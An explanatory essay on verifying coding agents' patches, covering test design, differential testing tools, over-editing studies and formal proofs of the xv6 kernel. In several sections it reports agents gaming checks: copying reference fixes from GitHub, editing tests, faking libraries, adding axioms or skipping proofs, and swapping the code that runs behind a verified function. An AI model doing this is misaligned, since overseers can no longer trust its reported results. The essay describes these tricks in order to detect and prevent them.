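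Hiding tests from the agent doesn't make them better. Candidate B would pass the first three whether or not the agent could see them. Hiding an overly strict test makes it even less fair, because the agent can't discover the unstated requirement.

When a project is public, an agent may find the solution even if the tests are hidden. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference patch from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those when they blocked access to the site. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied fixes from a project's stored history. A model can also know the solution from its training. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description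 didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. This matters little for the shop, because its solution isn't on the internet.

Protecting the test files prevents an agent from weakening or deleting a test. This was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code to suit a specific test. Test results also depend on other files, such as the program that runs the tests and the libraries it loads. Dan and colleagues found agents that passed because they had created a fake version of a missing library outside their patch. Applying only the submitted patch to a fresh copy of the project and running the tests there keeps out such files. A fake library inside the patch would still get through, so somebody has to look for that separately.

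Protection can also cause false failures. In 44 runs, the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change, and the old grading software couldn't install the tests. Restoring those files before grading solved the problem.

Because the agent may edit `test_pricing.py`, the shop's owner should keep a separate copy of the original tests, add the checks at 9999, 10000 and 5000 cents, and run them on a fresh copy of the shop. The owner can also run the agent's tests, but if the agent misunderstood the task, those tests may pass even though the code does the wrong thing.

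## Comparing behaviour before and after the change

Every test needs an expected result. For behaviour that should stay the same, the shop's owner can use the original program's output instead of writing one. The owner runs both versions of the program on the same orders, lists the orders where the results differ, and decides whether each difference is welcome. Nobody has to think of the shipping rule beforehand, because if the change breaks it, an order of 50 euros will appear on the list.

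### The differences in the shop

The shop's functions are so quick that a loop can compare the price of every order up to 200 euros:

```python
for s in range(20001):
    if old.total(s) != new.total(s):
        print(s, old.total(s), new.total(s))
```

Here `old` and `new` are `pricing.py` before and after the change. With similar loops for the invoice and the shipping rule, the owner would find differences at these sums, in cents:

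| | Price | Invoice | Free shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10000 | 10000 | none |
| Candidate B | 9901 to 10000 | 9901 to 10000 | none |
| Candidate C | 10000 | 10000 | 5000 |
| Candidate D | 10000 | 10000 | none |

The owner wanted only the price and the invoice to change, and only at 10000. B changes the price at 100 sums, and 99 of those changes are unwanted. C also changes shipping at 5000, which nobody asked for.

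A and D have identical rows, although A's invoice is wrong. At 10000 cents, A changes the amount to pay from 10000 to 9000, as the owner wanted. The discount line is missing both before and after the change, so its absence doesn't count as a difference. Comparing a change with the original program is good at exposing unwanted effects but poor at exposing omissions. An agent that did nothing would produce an empty list of differences. The owner therefore also has to confirm that every requested effect is there, for example by reading the whole new invoice.

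The length of the list depends on which functions the owner compares. Candidate C changes the result of `exceeds` for every pair of equal numbers, but the shop only compares sums with 5000 and 10000, so customers can notice the change only at those two sums. As with frame conditions, it is usually best to compare what customers and other programs can observe.

### Why no checker can always answer

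The loop covers only 20,001 orders. No checker can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike on every input.

To see why, suppose somebody had written one and called it `same`. Take any program `P` and define two functions:

```python
def f(s):
    return s

def g(s):
    P()
    return s
```

`f` and `g` return the same results if `P` eventually finishes, but `g` never returns anything if `P` runs forever. So `same(f, g)` would reveal whether `P` finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

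Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether that program has it. "Gives 10% off orders of 100 euros or more" is such a property, so checking a program against a specification has the same limit as comparing two programs.

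The theorem rules out one procedure that works for all programs, but people and tools can still settle many particular cases, including the shop. Practical methods accept some restriction in return:

| Method | What it can prove | Where it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Regression verification | Two functions agree on every input for which both finish | The two versions repeat their work in ways that don't line up |
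| Bounded symbolic comparison | Two functions agree on all runs up to a set length, or differ on a particular input | Runs beyond the limit, and conditions that are too hard to solve |
| Differential testing | Two programs differ on a particular input | It can't prove that there are no differences |

### Proving that two versions agree

Regression verification tries to prove that a program behaves like its own earlier version. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, show the simplest way to set up the problem, which is to put both versions into one program and ask an ordinary verification tool to prove that their results are always equal:

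```
s = any value
assert old_total(s) == new_total(s)
```

This does not use the similarity between the versions. In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman argue that similarity should make the proof easier in practice, because nobody has to specify what the program should do and the problem splits naturally into smaller ones. Also, for most loops and recursive functions (functions that call themselves), the tool already has the statement it needs for the proof, which is that equal inputs give equal outputs.

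Their Regression Verification Tool (RVT) works roughly as follows:

1. It pairs each function in the old program with its counterpart in the new one, and starts with those at the bottom, which other functions call.
2. It rewrites loops as recursive functions.
3. It replaces the recursive calls in both versions with the same placeholder. The tool assumes only that the placeholder returns equal outputs for equal inputs.
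4. It tries to prove that the two functions agree. This is an argument by induction, because it assumes that the inner calls agree and shows that the outer ones then agree too.
5. If the proof succeeds, it uses a placeholder for this pair of functions wherever other functions call them, and moves up to the callers.

For candidate D, a tool of this kind could prove that `free_shipping` behaves the same for every possible order, because neither it nor `exceeds` has changed. It would fail to prove the same for `total`, and could report 10000 as a counterexample. In the special-case rewrite, the two versions of `exceeds` differ, so the tool has to examine their code instead of using a placeholder. It can still prove that the results of `free_shipping` are unchanged, because `free_shipping` never reaches the special case for 10000.

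RVT usually can't prove two functions equivalent when their inner calls don't match. Sayedoff and Strichman compare two versions of a function for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For the input 4, one version calls itself with 3 and 2, and the other with 2 and 1. The placeholder's result for 3 has no counterpart in the other version, so the proof fails although the functions are equivalent. Expanding one of the calls by one level makes them match, and Sayedoff and Strichman automated this expansion. No expansion helps if one version adds up a list from the front and the other from the back. A failed proof is therefore evidence of a difference only if it comes with an input for which the two versions behave differently.

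Even a successful proof shows only that the new program is as good as the old one, including its faults. For a bug fix, complete agreement would mean that the fix hadn't worked. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, therefore use a weaker condition:

```
the old result is right  ⇒  the new result equals the old result
```

For the shop's prices, the old program's results are all correct except the one at 10000. B breaks the condition at 99 amounts, while A, C and D satisfy it. The condition doesn't restrict the new program's results where the old ones were wrong, and a version that charged nothing for an order of 100 euros would also satisfy it, so the owner still needs a test for the new behaviour.

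Charalambous and colleagues also limit the comparison to behaviour that affects the rest of the program. In their example, a function should shrink a box by a fixed margin but doesn't reduce the height, and the developer fixes this. Another function uses only the box's width, so a language model proposes a partial description of the old function that covers only the width. A verifier proves that the old function satisfies this description, and would reject a false one. The tool then replaces the old function with the description and checks that the new function gives the same width, so it doesn't report the corrected height as a fault.

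On EqBench-C, a collection of pairs of C programs, the tool never proved equivalence for two programs that behave differently, and it found nine pairs that were wrongly labelled as equivalent. The tool's guarantee doesn't cover changes that make a program run forever where it used to finish.

### Following every path up to a limit

Symbolic execution is a way of running a program with an unknown in place of a number. At each branch, the tool follows both paths and records the condition that leads to each. For the price in the original shop and in candidate B, this gives three cases:

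| Condition | Original price | Candidate B's price |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 9900 | s | s |
| 9900 < s ≤ 10000 | s | s − s // 10 |
| s > 10000 | s − s // 10 | s − s // 10 |

A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then searches each case for a sum that makes the two prices differ. It finds such sums only in the middle row, where all 100 whole numbers do this. This proves that B leaves every other price unchanged, however large the order, while the loop covered only orders up to 200 euros.

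The shop's functions have few paths because they contain no loops. Each repetition of a loop adds more paths, so a bounded comparison stops after a set number of repetitions. Suppose the shop used a loop to add up the items in an order, and the limit was ten repetitions. The comparison could then prove that the versions agree on orders of up to ten items, but it would miss an error that began with the eleventh. Charalambous and colleagues point out that even a bounded check takes a lot of computation, because it has to consider each function together with all its side effects.

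### Testora: asking whether a difference was intended

Differential testing is easier to apply to large projects, because it only requires running both versions on the same inputs. But most changes are supposed to alter something, so a tool that reported every difference as a fault would mostly produce false alarms. Testora, which Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, presents, compares each difference with the stated purpose of the pull request. It works in five steps:

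1. It skips pull requests that change only tests or documentation, and those that change more than three source files.
2. It gives a language model the diff and the names of the edited functions, and asks for short programs that use them in ordinary and unusual ways. This yields up to 40 tests.
3. It builds the project as it was before and after the pull request, in two isolated environments, and runs every test in both.
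4. It discards a test if the outputs are equal, if both versions fail with an error, or if the difference disappears when it runs the test again.
5. It shows the model each remaining difference with the pull request's title, description and discussion, and asks five questions. They cover whether the difference is noteworthy, whether chance could explain it, whether the test uses only public functions, whether its inputs are legal, and whether the result matches the developer's intent.

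Testora reports a difference only if all five answers suggest an unintended change in behaviour.

One pull request for SciPy, a scientific computing library, was meant to let a function that estimates entropy accept more kinds of arrays. Testora found that the function's result for the same 14 numbers had changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The description gave no reason for the calculation to change, and the developers had accepted the pull request without noticing the change.

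In four Python projects, Testora found 19 pull requests that had broken something and 11 that had accidentally fixed a bug. Pradel reported the 13 faults that were still present. Developers confirmed 10 and had fixed 8 by March 2025. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees.

The model was less good at judging which differences were intended. Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, of which 25 were unintended. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, flagged 60% of the unintended ones, and 58% of the differences it flagged were in fact unintended. It therefore found about 15 faults or accidental fixes, missed 10 and raised 11 false alarms. When Pradel asked the model only whether the difference was intended, it caught 91% of the unintended ones, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. The larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did no better overall.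 All three models are now old, and a current one might well do better.

When a developer uses Testora on an agent's work, it also matters who wrote the pull request. If the agent that produced candidate C described its work as "making the shop's limits inclusive", free shipping at 50 euros would match the stated intent. It would be safer to give the model the owner's task description instead of the agent's summary.

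### Reaching the changed code

Testora can compare versions only where its tests reach the changed code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) extends Testora by tracing the calls that lead to an edited function, to find which public function the model should start from. After each round, it also shows the model which changed lines the tests have missed.

The comparison covered 439 pull requests and used GPT-5-mini for every tool. Testora found a difference in behaviour in 251 pull requests, and in 277 when it generated nearly five times as many tests. DiffTestGen found one in 350, with only slightly more tests than the original Testora. Telling the model how to reach the changed code therefore helped much more than asking it for more tests. In one pull request, the developers had added a single line that neither version of Testora ran, because every test Testora generated failed when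 trying to load the function.

DiffTestGen was the only tool to find differences in 70 of the pull requests. Hu and colleagues passed a sample of these differences to Testora's classifier, which flagged seven pull requests, and they confirmed real faults in five. The developers had already found and fixed two of the five. In another 69 pull requests, no tool found a difference. Most of these reorganised code or made similar changes that shouldn't affect results, so many may have had no difference to find.

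A company can ask the engineer whether a change in behaviour was intended, instead of relying on a model's judgement. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass before a change and fail after it. In its more successful version, a model guesses the purpose of the change and what could go wrong. It deliberately puts those mistakes into the old code, as in mutation testing, and writes tests that detect them. The system then runs the tests on the real change. This version found at least one difference in 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for a version that ignored the purpose.

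After automatic filters removed many likely false alarms, the team asked engineers in 41 short messages whether a difference was intended. Eight of the differences were bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The engineers said that dismissing an intended difference took only a few minutes, so a hit rate of eight in 41 may be acceptable. The system concentrated on high-risk changes, so that rate may not hold for other changes.

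### PatchDiff: comparing with the developers' own patch

Researchers who grade agents on past issues can compare a change with the reference patch as well as with the original program. This can reveal what the change left out. For example, if D were the reference patch, candidate A would differ from it at 10000 cents, where D prints a discount line and A doesn't.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built a tool called PatchDiff for this comparison. Given an agent's patch and the reference patch, it takes the following steps:

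1. It skips the pair if the two patches are identical apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the edited code. It selects up to 10 functions that the tests call directly and that lead to an edit in the fewest steps.
3. For each function, it asks a language model to reason about how the patches differ and to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It requests 10 answers and gives the model two chances to repair tests that don't work.
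4. It runs each promising test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

The sample was 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They came from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, which solved between 53% and 62% of the tasks. The best current models solve nearly 90%, so the results describe an older generation of agents. The model used to write tests was also old, a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini.

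PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. None of the benchmark's tests included such a point, but one of PatchDiff's did.

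Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand to find out what caused the differences:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches changed the same behaviour, but in different ways | 36 |
| The agent changed something extra | 21 |
| The patches had no behavioural change in common | 16 |
| The agent left out something the developers changed | 4 |

Extra changes were about five times as common as omissions. Some extra changes added special handling for unusual inputs, which can make a program more robust but can also break something.

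The study also found a much simpler weakness, which is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the 877 passing patches (7.8%) failed a functional test that the reference patch passed. Reviewers can catch such failures by running the whole test suite before they accept an agent's change.

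### When a difference is not an error

A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be right. Of the 77 patches examined by hand, Wang and colleagues judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%, depending on how many of the undecided ones are wrong.

In most of the undecided cases, the issue didn't specify the detail on which the patches differed. In one, users of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save certain figures to a file. With CodeStory's fix, a saved figure loaded without its canvas, the object on which the library draws, whereas the developers' fix kept the canvas available. The issue didn't mention what should happen to the canvas, so either result could be acceptable.

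Two of the four patches judged correct differed because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue. The other two differed only on illegal inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

The same could happen in the shop example. If a developer had fixed the discount with candidate C, C would be the reference patch. D would then differ from it at 5000 cents and look suspicious, although D is right and C is wrong.

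Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, including some that only the full test suite exposed. Later studies of newer agents on the same benchmark reported 7.6% and 19.8%. The estimate counts undecided patches as acceptable and leaves out errors that neither PatchDiff nor the project's tests detected, so the true share may well be higher.

### Removing one block at a time

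An agent can also do the task and then change more than it needed to, which researchers call over-editing. Comparing the sizes of patches is a poor way to measure it, because a long patch may consist mostly of useful tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined the parts of each patch separately, using a method called Delta Residue Attribution:

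1. Replay the agent's recorded edits, and keep the run only if they reproduce the submitted patch exactly.
2. Divide the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, and sort them into code, tests, documentation and so on.
3. Undo one block, leave the others in place, and rerun the task's tests.
4. Count the block as needed if a test now fails, and as unneeded if they all still pass.
5. Trace the block back to the step at which the agent wrote it.

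A patch's score is the share of its code blocks that are needed:

```
necessity = needed code blocks ÷ all code blocks
```

Candidate D has two code blocks, the edits to `total` and `print_invoice`. If the tests check only prices, they still pass when the second block is undone, so the method counts the invoice edit as unneeded. "Unneeded" means only that these tests pass without the block, so the owner may still want it.

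The November 2026 study covers 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI with 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE. Goel and colleagues graded the developers' patches the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 1.09 times as many excluding test files. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all from Google's Gemini Flash series, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, which has tasks to build larger features, about 20% of the agents' code was unneeded, compared with 21% of the developers'.

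The averages understate the share of unneeded code blocks in both groups' patches. A patch with a single block always scores 100%, because undoing that block restores the original code, and about half of the developers' patches had only one. Across all the blocks on SWE-bench Verified, about 26% of the agents' and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small scripts to call the code with and without each unneeded block, and the researchers could run this comparison for 3,559 of the agents' 3,987 blocks. The behaviour changed in 89% of these comparisons, for example because the program raised or suppressed an error on some inputs. A reviewer therefore can't safely skip such a block just because every test passes without it.

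Agents also rarely left debugging code behind. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps where the agent was exploring the code or reproducing the fault, while 83% came from steps where it wrote the fix. Cleaning up after debugging would therefore remove very few of these blocks.

### Why a second check reversed the comparison

The task's tests miss some behaviour that matters, so Goel and colleagues tried a second definition of "needed". It also accepts an untested block if the developers' patch behaves like the agent's patch with the block and unlike the version without it. This put the agents behind the developers. A third definition, which accepts any block that changes behaviour, put them slightly ahead again:

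| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task test fails without it | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| Or the developers' patch behaves like the version with the block | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| Or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

The second definition is much easier for developers to satisfy because the standard of comparison is their own patch, which already contains their blocks. All 363 of the developers' untested blocks that changed behaviour therefore counted as needed. An agent's block counted as needed only if it had the same effect as the developers' patch, which was true of 1,263 of the agents' 3,151 untested blocks that changed behaviour.

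So the reversal shows that agents often change behaviour that the developers left alone, not that developers write less unnecessary code. In 1,586 cases, the developers' patch behaved like the agent's patch with the block removed. Some of these extra effects may be sensible precautions and others may be faults. As with PatchDiff, the difference alone doesn't show which, and no human reviewers judged the blocks.

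### What the agents' own tests were worth

Agents edited test files in 81.5% of their patches on SWE-bench Verified. Goel and colleagues assessed these tests by inserting 1,962 small faults into the agents' code for 271 tasks. The tests the agents added caught 68.1% of the faults, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the hidden tests missed.

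Agent-written tests are thus worth keeping because they can reveal later damage to the code, but they are weaker evidence that the code was correct when the agent wrote it. All these patches had already passed the hidden tests, so the experiment didn't include agents that had misunderstood the task and written tests to match their misunderstanding. In about half of the patches with new tests, the agent wrote all of them after its last necessary code edit. The agent ran a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards in only 8.7% of the patches with new tests. A failure before the fix shows that the test can detect the original fault.

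### What automatic pruning removed by mistake

Goel and colleagues tried to remove the unneeded blocks automatically. The hidden tests aren't available in ordinary work, so their program used the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones. It undid each code block in turn and left it out if those tests still passed, but always kept at least one block. They could do this for only 2,495 patches, because many of the other runs had no suitable test command.

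The program removed 863 blocks, including 67.3% of the unneeded ones under the second definition. But only 46.3% of the blocks it removed were unneeded. Most of the needed blocks it removed produced behaviour that neither set of tests exercised. After pruning, 10.9% of the patches failed the hidden tests, which all of them had passed before.

A more cautious method was to show a model the finished patch and ask it to justify each block. About two-thirds of the blocks the model then removed were unneeded, and only 1.8% of the patches the researchers retested stopped working. But the method found just 35.5% of the unneeded code.

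In the shop example, pruning could undo the only correct solution. Suppose the agent writes candidate D and tests the price at 9999 and 10000 cents, but not the invoice. The program would keep the edit to `total`, because a test fails without it, and remove the edit to `print_invoice`. The result is candidate A, with its faulty invoice.

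## What a proof leaves open

Suppose a proof checker, a program that inspects every step of a formal proof, accepts a proof that candidate D satisfies the price, invoice and shipping clauses. The proof applies to every possible order, which no practical set of tests could cover. But it depends on several assumptions, and it covers only the properties written into the specification.

### What the owner still has to trust

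Even with an accepted proof, the shop can go wrong if one of these parts is faulty:

| Trusted part | What could go wrong in the shop |
|---|---|
| The proof checker | A bug makes it accept a false step. |
| The model of the programming language | It leaves out that Python code in another file can replace `total` while the program runs. |
| The compiler or interpreter, which turns code into actions of the processor | It calculates `s // 10` wrongly. |
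| The hardware | A faulty memory chip turns 9000 into 9001. |
| Assumptions about the environment | The card terminal charges its own amount, not the one on the invoice. |

Unlike a proof, a test that runs the shop on its real computer exercises the interpreter, the hardware and perhaps the card terminal together, although only for the orders tried. A verified program is therefore still worth testing.

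A project can also shorten the list. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, did this for xv6, a small teaching operating system. They verified its 6,657-line kernel, the central program that shares out the processors, memory and disk. Claude Code agents wrote the proofs for Rocq, a widely used proof checker, while the two researchers planned the work and helped design the specifications. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers.

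Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, not its source code. If the compiler had introduced an error that broke the theorem, the proof would have failed, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a model of the language C. The main things left to trust are:

- the Rocq checker
- a script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq
- the official model of the RISC-V processor, and the tool that translates it into Rocq
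- the researchers' own models of shared memory, devices and power failures

The researchers tested the models with 77 short programs, using an emulator (software that imitates a computer), a physical board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their disk model carried out requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected this and several others but left some in place. The 77 tests also can't cover everything a computer might do.

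### Faults in the models

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in a program that runs on it, one in the official processor model, and one in the tool that translates this model for Lean, another proof checker.

The bug in the processor model concerned the page table, which records the memory each program may use. When a processor marked an entry as used, the model wrote the entry back without checking whether another processor had just deleted it, so a deleted entry could reappear. The researchers noticed the bug because they couldn't complete a proof, and the model's developers agreed it was real.

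But if a model behaves better than the real hardware, no proof fails, and a bug in the software can go unnoticed. This could have happened with xv6. A processor keeps copies of recent instructions in a cache, and on RISC-V these copies can be out of date after a new program replaces an old one in memory. The kernel has to execute a `fence.i` instruction to prevent this, but xv6 didn't, so the processor could run leftover instructions from the earlier program.

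The first version of the paper, from September 2026, included a proof of the kernel, but its model didn't include out-of-date copies of instructions, so the proof could not have revealed that `fence.i` was missing. In the researchers' tests, the physical board ran old instructions but the emulator did not. The researchers have since added out-of-date copies to the model and `fence.i` to the kernel.

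### Why people can skip most of the specifications

A large proof needs a specification for almost every function, and xv6 has about 85,000 lines of them. Fortunately, a single theorem about the whole system makes it unnecessary to trust each one. The shop shows why. Let E be a specification of `exceeds`:

```
1.  exceeds satisfies E
2.  if exceeds satisfies E, free_shipping(s) is true exactly when s > 5000
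3.  so free_shipping(s) is true exactly when s > 5000
```

E doesn't appear in the third line. If E describes something that `exceeds` doesn't do, the proof of the first line fails, and if E is too weak, the proof of the second line fails. So the owner only needs to read the third line to know what the proof establishes.

This arrangement exposed a real bug in xv6. Two parts of the kernel wrote characters to the same output queue, each after checking that the queue had room. The researchers proved each part correct separately. But if both parts checked at the same moment, both could write to the last free place. The researchers found the conflict when they tried to combine the proofs, because both proofs assumed exclusive control of the queue.

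The final theorem is about what a user sees on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the console can show only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors in response. The theorem also covers several other commands, and it still holds if the power fails and the system restarts.

The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The final theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,200 lines generated from the official processor model, besides standard libraries and copies of the verified programs. These lines are about 1.6% of the total. That is still a lot to read, but other projects can also use and check the processor model.

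Reading the intermediate specifications can still be worthwhile. In xv6, a request to kill process number 0 marked an unused slot, so some future process would die as soon as it started. This violated none of the kernel's safety conditions, but the researchers noticed it because the accurate specification of `kill` looked odd.

### Properties that a specification may omit

Many proofs establish only that a program's result is right if it finishes. Under that reading, this version of `total` satisfies the price clause:

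```python
def total(s):
    while s >= 10000:
        pass
    return s
```

A version of `total` that returns the right price for small orders and runs forever for large ones never returns a wrong price. To rule it out, the owner needs a separate proof that `total` always finishes. The xv6 theorem has a similar limit, because a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it prints.

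Specifications also seldom limit running time. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents write programs and prove them correct. It includes a library that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The paper reports that three of the four agent set-ups replaced the library's efficient method with one that tries every possible assignment. The new program is correct and much easier to verify, but 20 workers and 20 jobs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments, which would take some 77 years to try at a billion per second.

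A proof about a program running alone may not hold when other programs run at the same time. The xv6 proof is unusual because it covers simultaneous activity by several processors and devices, but it doesn't rule out one process obtaining another's data. *Vero* mostly leaves out concurrent programs because their specifications are hard to translate into Lean.

Readability is harder still to specify. A proof would not make the special-case rewrite of `exceeds` any easier to maintain.

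### Proofs of the wrong claim

An agent under instructions to produce an accepted proof may get one without proving what the owner asked for. With candidate C, which wrongly ships orders of 50 euros for free, it could do so in several ways:

- It could change the shipping clause from `s > 5000` to `s >= 5000`, which C satisfies.
- It could skip the proof. Rocq has a command, `Admitted`, that accepts a theorem without a proof and doesn't report an error.
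- It could add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An axiom that `exceeds(5000, 5000)` is false would contradict C's code, and anything follows from a contradiction.

When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify a function that allocates files, the agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it hadn't recognised.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, present an agent for writing Rocq proofs and a procedure for deciding whether to accept its work:

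1. Run Rocq on the whole project, and reject the proof if Rocq reports an error.
2. Compare the theorem's statement with a copy made before the agent started.
3. Search the file for commands that skip a proof, ignoring comments and quoted text.
4. Compare the project with the original to find any new axioms.

The agent's statement that it has finished does not count. In a single run under these rules, RAIN proved 91 of 100 theorems sampled from real projects. OpenAI's general-purpose agent Codex did about as well, succeeding in 94.7% of attempts with GPT-5.4, compared with 92.7% for RAIN with the same model. Most of the theorems were fairly easy, since 89 had human proofs of at most 30 steps.

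An agent can also change what a theorem means without changing its wording, by editing a definition that the theorem uses. Ye and colleagues prevent this by taking a fresh copy of the project and adding only the parts that the agent was supposed to write. They also look for new definitions that override standard ones. For example, an agent that redefined "less than or equal to" so that it is always true could prove that no customer pays more than the sum of the order, even if the program added a surcharge.

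The subtlest case came up during the benchmark's development. An agent had to write and verify a function that finds the cost of the shortest route through a network. For the proof, it defined the function as whatever answer the specification required, which made the proof trivial. It then used a feature of Lean to run different code in the function's place. That code matched the reference program's results on 20,440 generated networks, so testing found nothing wrong, but the proof was about a function that never ran. The benchmark now rejects any submission that uses this feature in its program code.

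None of these checks helps if the original statement is wrong. At one point, the xv6 project had a theorem that files survive a crash, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing about the files on the old one. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

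### Whole repositories and faulty specifications

Agents can now verify some complete repositories, though *Vero* shows that success is uneven. It contains 43 projects with 2,705 specifications, translated into Lean from Python and from languages designed for verification. Agents had 90 minutes for each project. In one version of the task they wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they wrote proofs for code they were given.

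| Agent set-up | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the counts are probably out of date. The gap between proving most specifications and proving all of them may last longer, and each unproved specification may hide a bug. The best set-up proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote the code itself, but it left 16 projects unfinished, nine of them with more than ten specifications unproved.

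In one project, a contract for storing digital money, every set-up proved the same 17 specifications about single operations and failed to prove the same six about sequences of operations. Proving those six requires a fact that stays true after every step, and the agents didn't manage to find and prove one.

Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification is faulty by showing that no program could satisfy it, that it contradicts another specification, or that the reference program violates it. In one conflict that human reviewers had missed, one specification required a function to give a special result for the character `=`, while another required it to reject every character between `9` and `A` in the computer's character order. That range includes `=`, so no program could satisfy both.

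The researchers confirmed 38 faulty specifications in nine projects this way and repaired them before the main experiment. Most either mistranslated the original program or left out a necessary condition, such as that two lists must have the same length. The method works best on specifications that are too strict. If the shop's specification lacked the shipping clause, the audit would find nothing, because D would satisfy the other two clauses.

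### Is program verification possible in principle?

People objected to program verification long before agents could write proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof alone gives mathematicians little confidence, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use the result. Even then, a flaw in one proof of the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, went unnoticed for 11 years. De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to read in this way, so people could only take them on faith. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing.

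McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, replied that supporters had always expected such proofs to be too long and dull to check by hand, so they wanted computers to check them. Tedium doesn't affect a proof-checking program, and it would reject the kind of gap that people overlooked in the four-colour proof.

Machine-written proofs also weaken the objection that proofs are hard to maintain when code changes. The xv6 researchers updated their proofs 26 times, each time for a new version of the kernel. A typical update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, although the slowest took over 12 hours.

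But the social part of the argument still applies to the theorem's statement. Although a computer can check 1.6 million lines of proof, people have to decide whether the theorem is worth proving, as the crash theorem shows. This is easier than judging the whole proof because there are fewer and shorter statements to judge, but verification helps only if somebody reads them.

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that verification cannot, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform. His reason was that algorithms can be verified by deduction because they are logical structures, but programs are causal models of those structures.

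Ladkin (2019), in the mailing-list post *Fetzer*, answered that verification compares a program with a specification, and that some of these comparisons are trivial. For example, every program satisfies a specification with no requirements. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify any program, but it doesn't show that a computer will behave as the proof assumes. Hahnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, separates the two issues by distinguishing the program as a mathematical object from the code that a machine executes. A proof can settle a question about the program, but conclusions about the code also depend on the machine.

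Fetzer was right that deduction alone can't guarantee what a physical device will do. Calculations can't guarantee what a bridge will do either, but engineers still find them useful. The xv6 project also reduced what it had to assume by proving its theorem about the compiled bytes and testing its processor model against a real board. The remaining assumptions are about hardware that many other people use and test.

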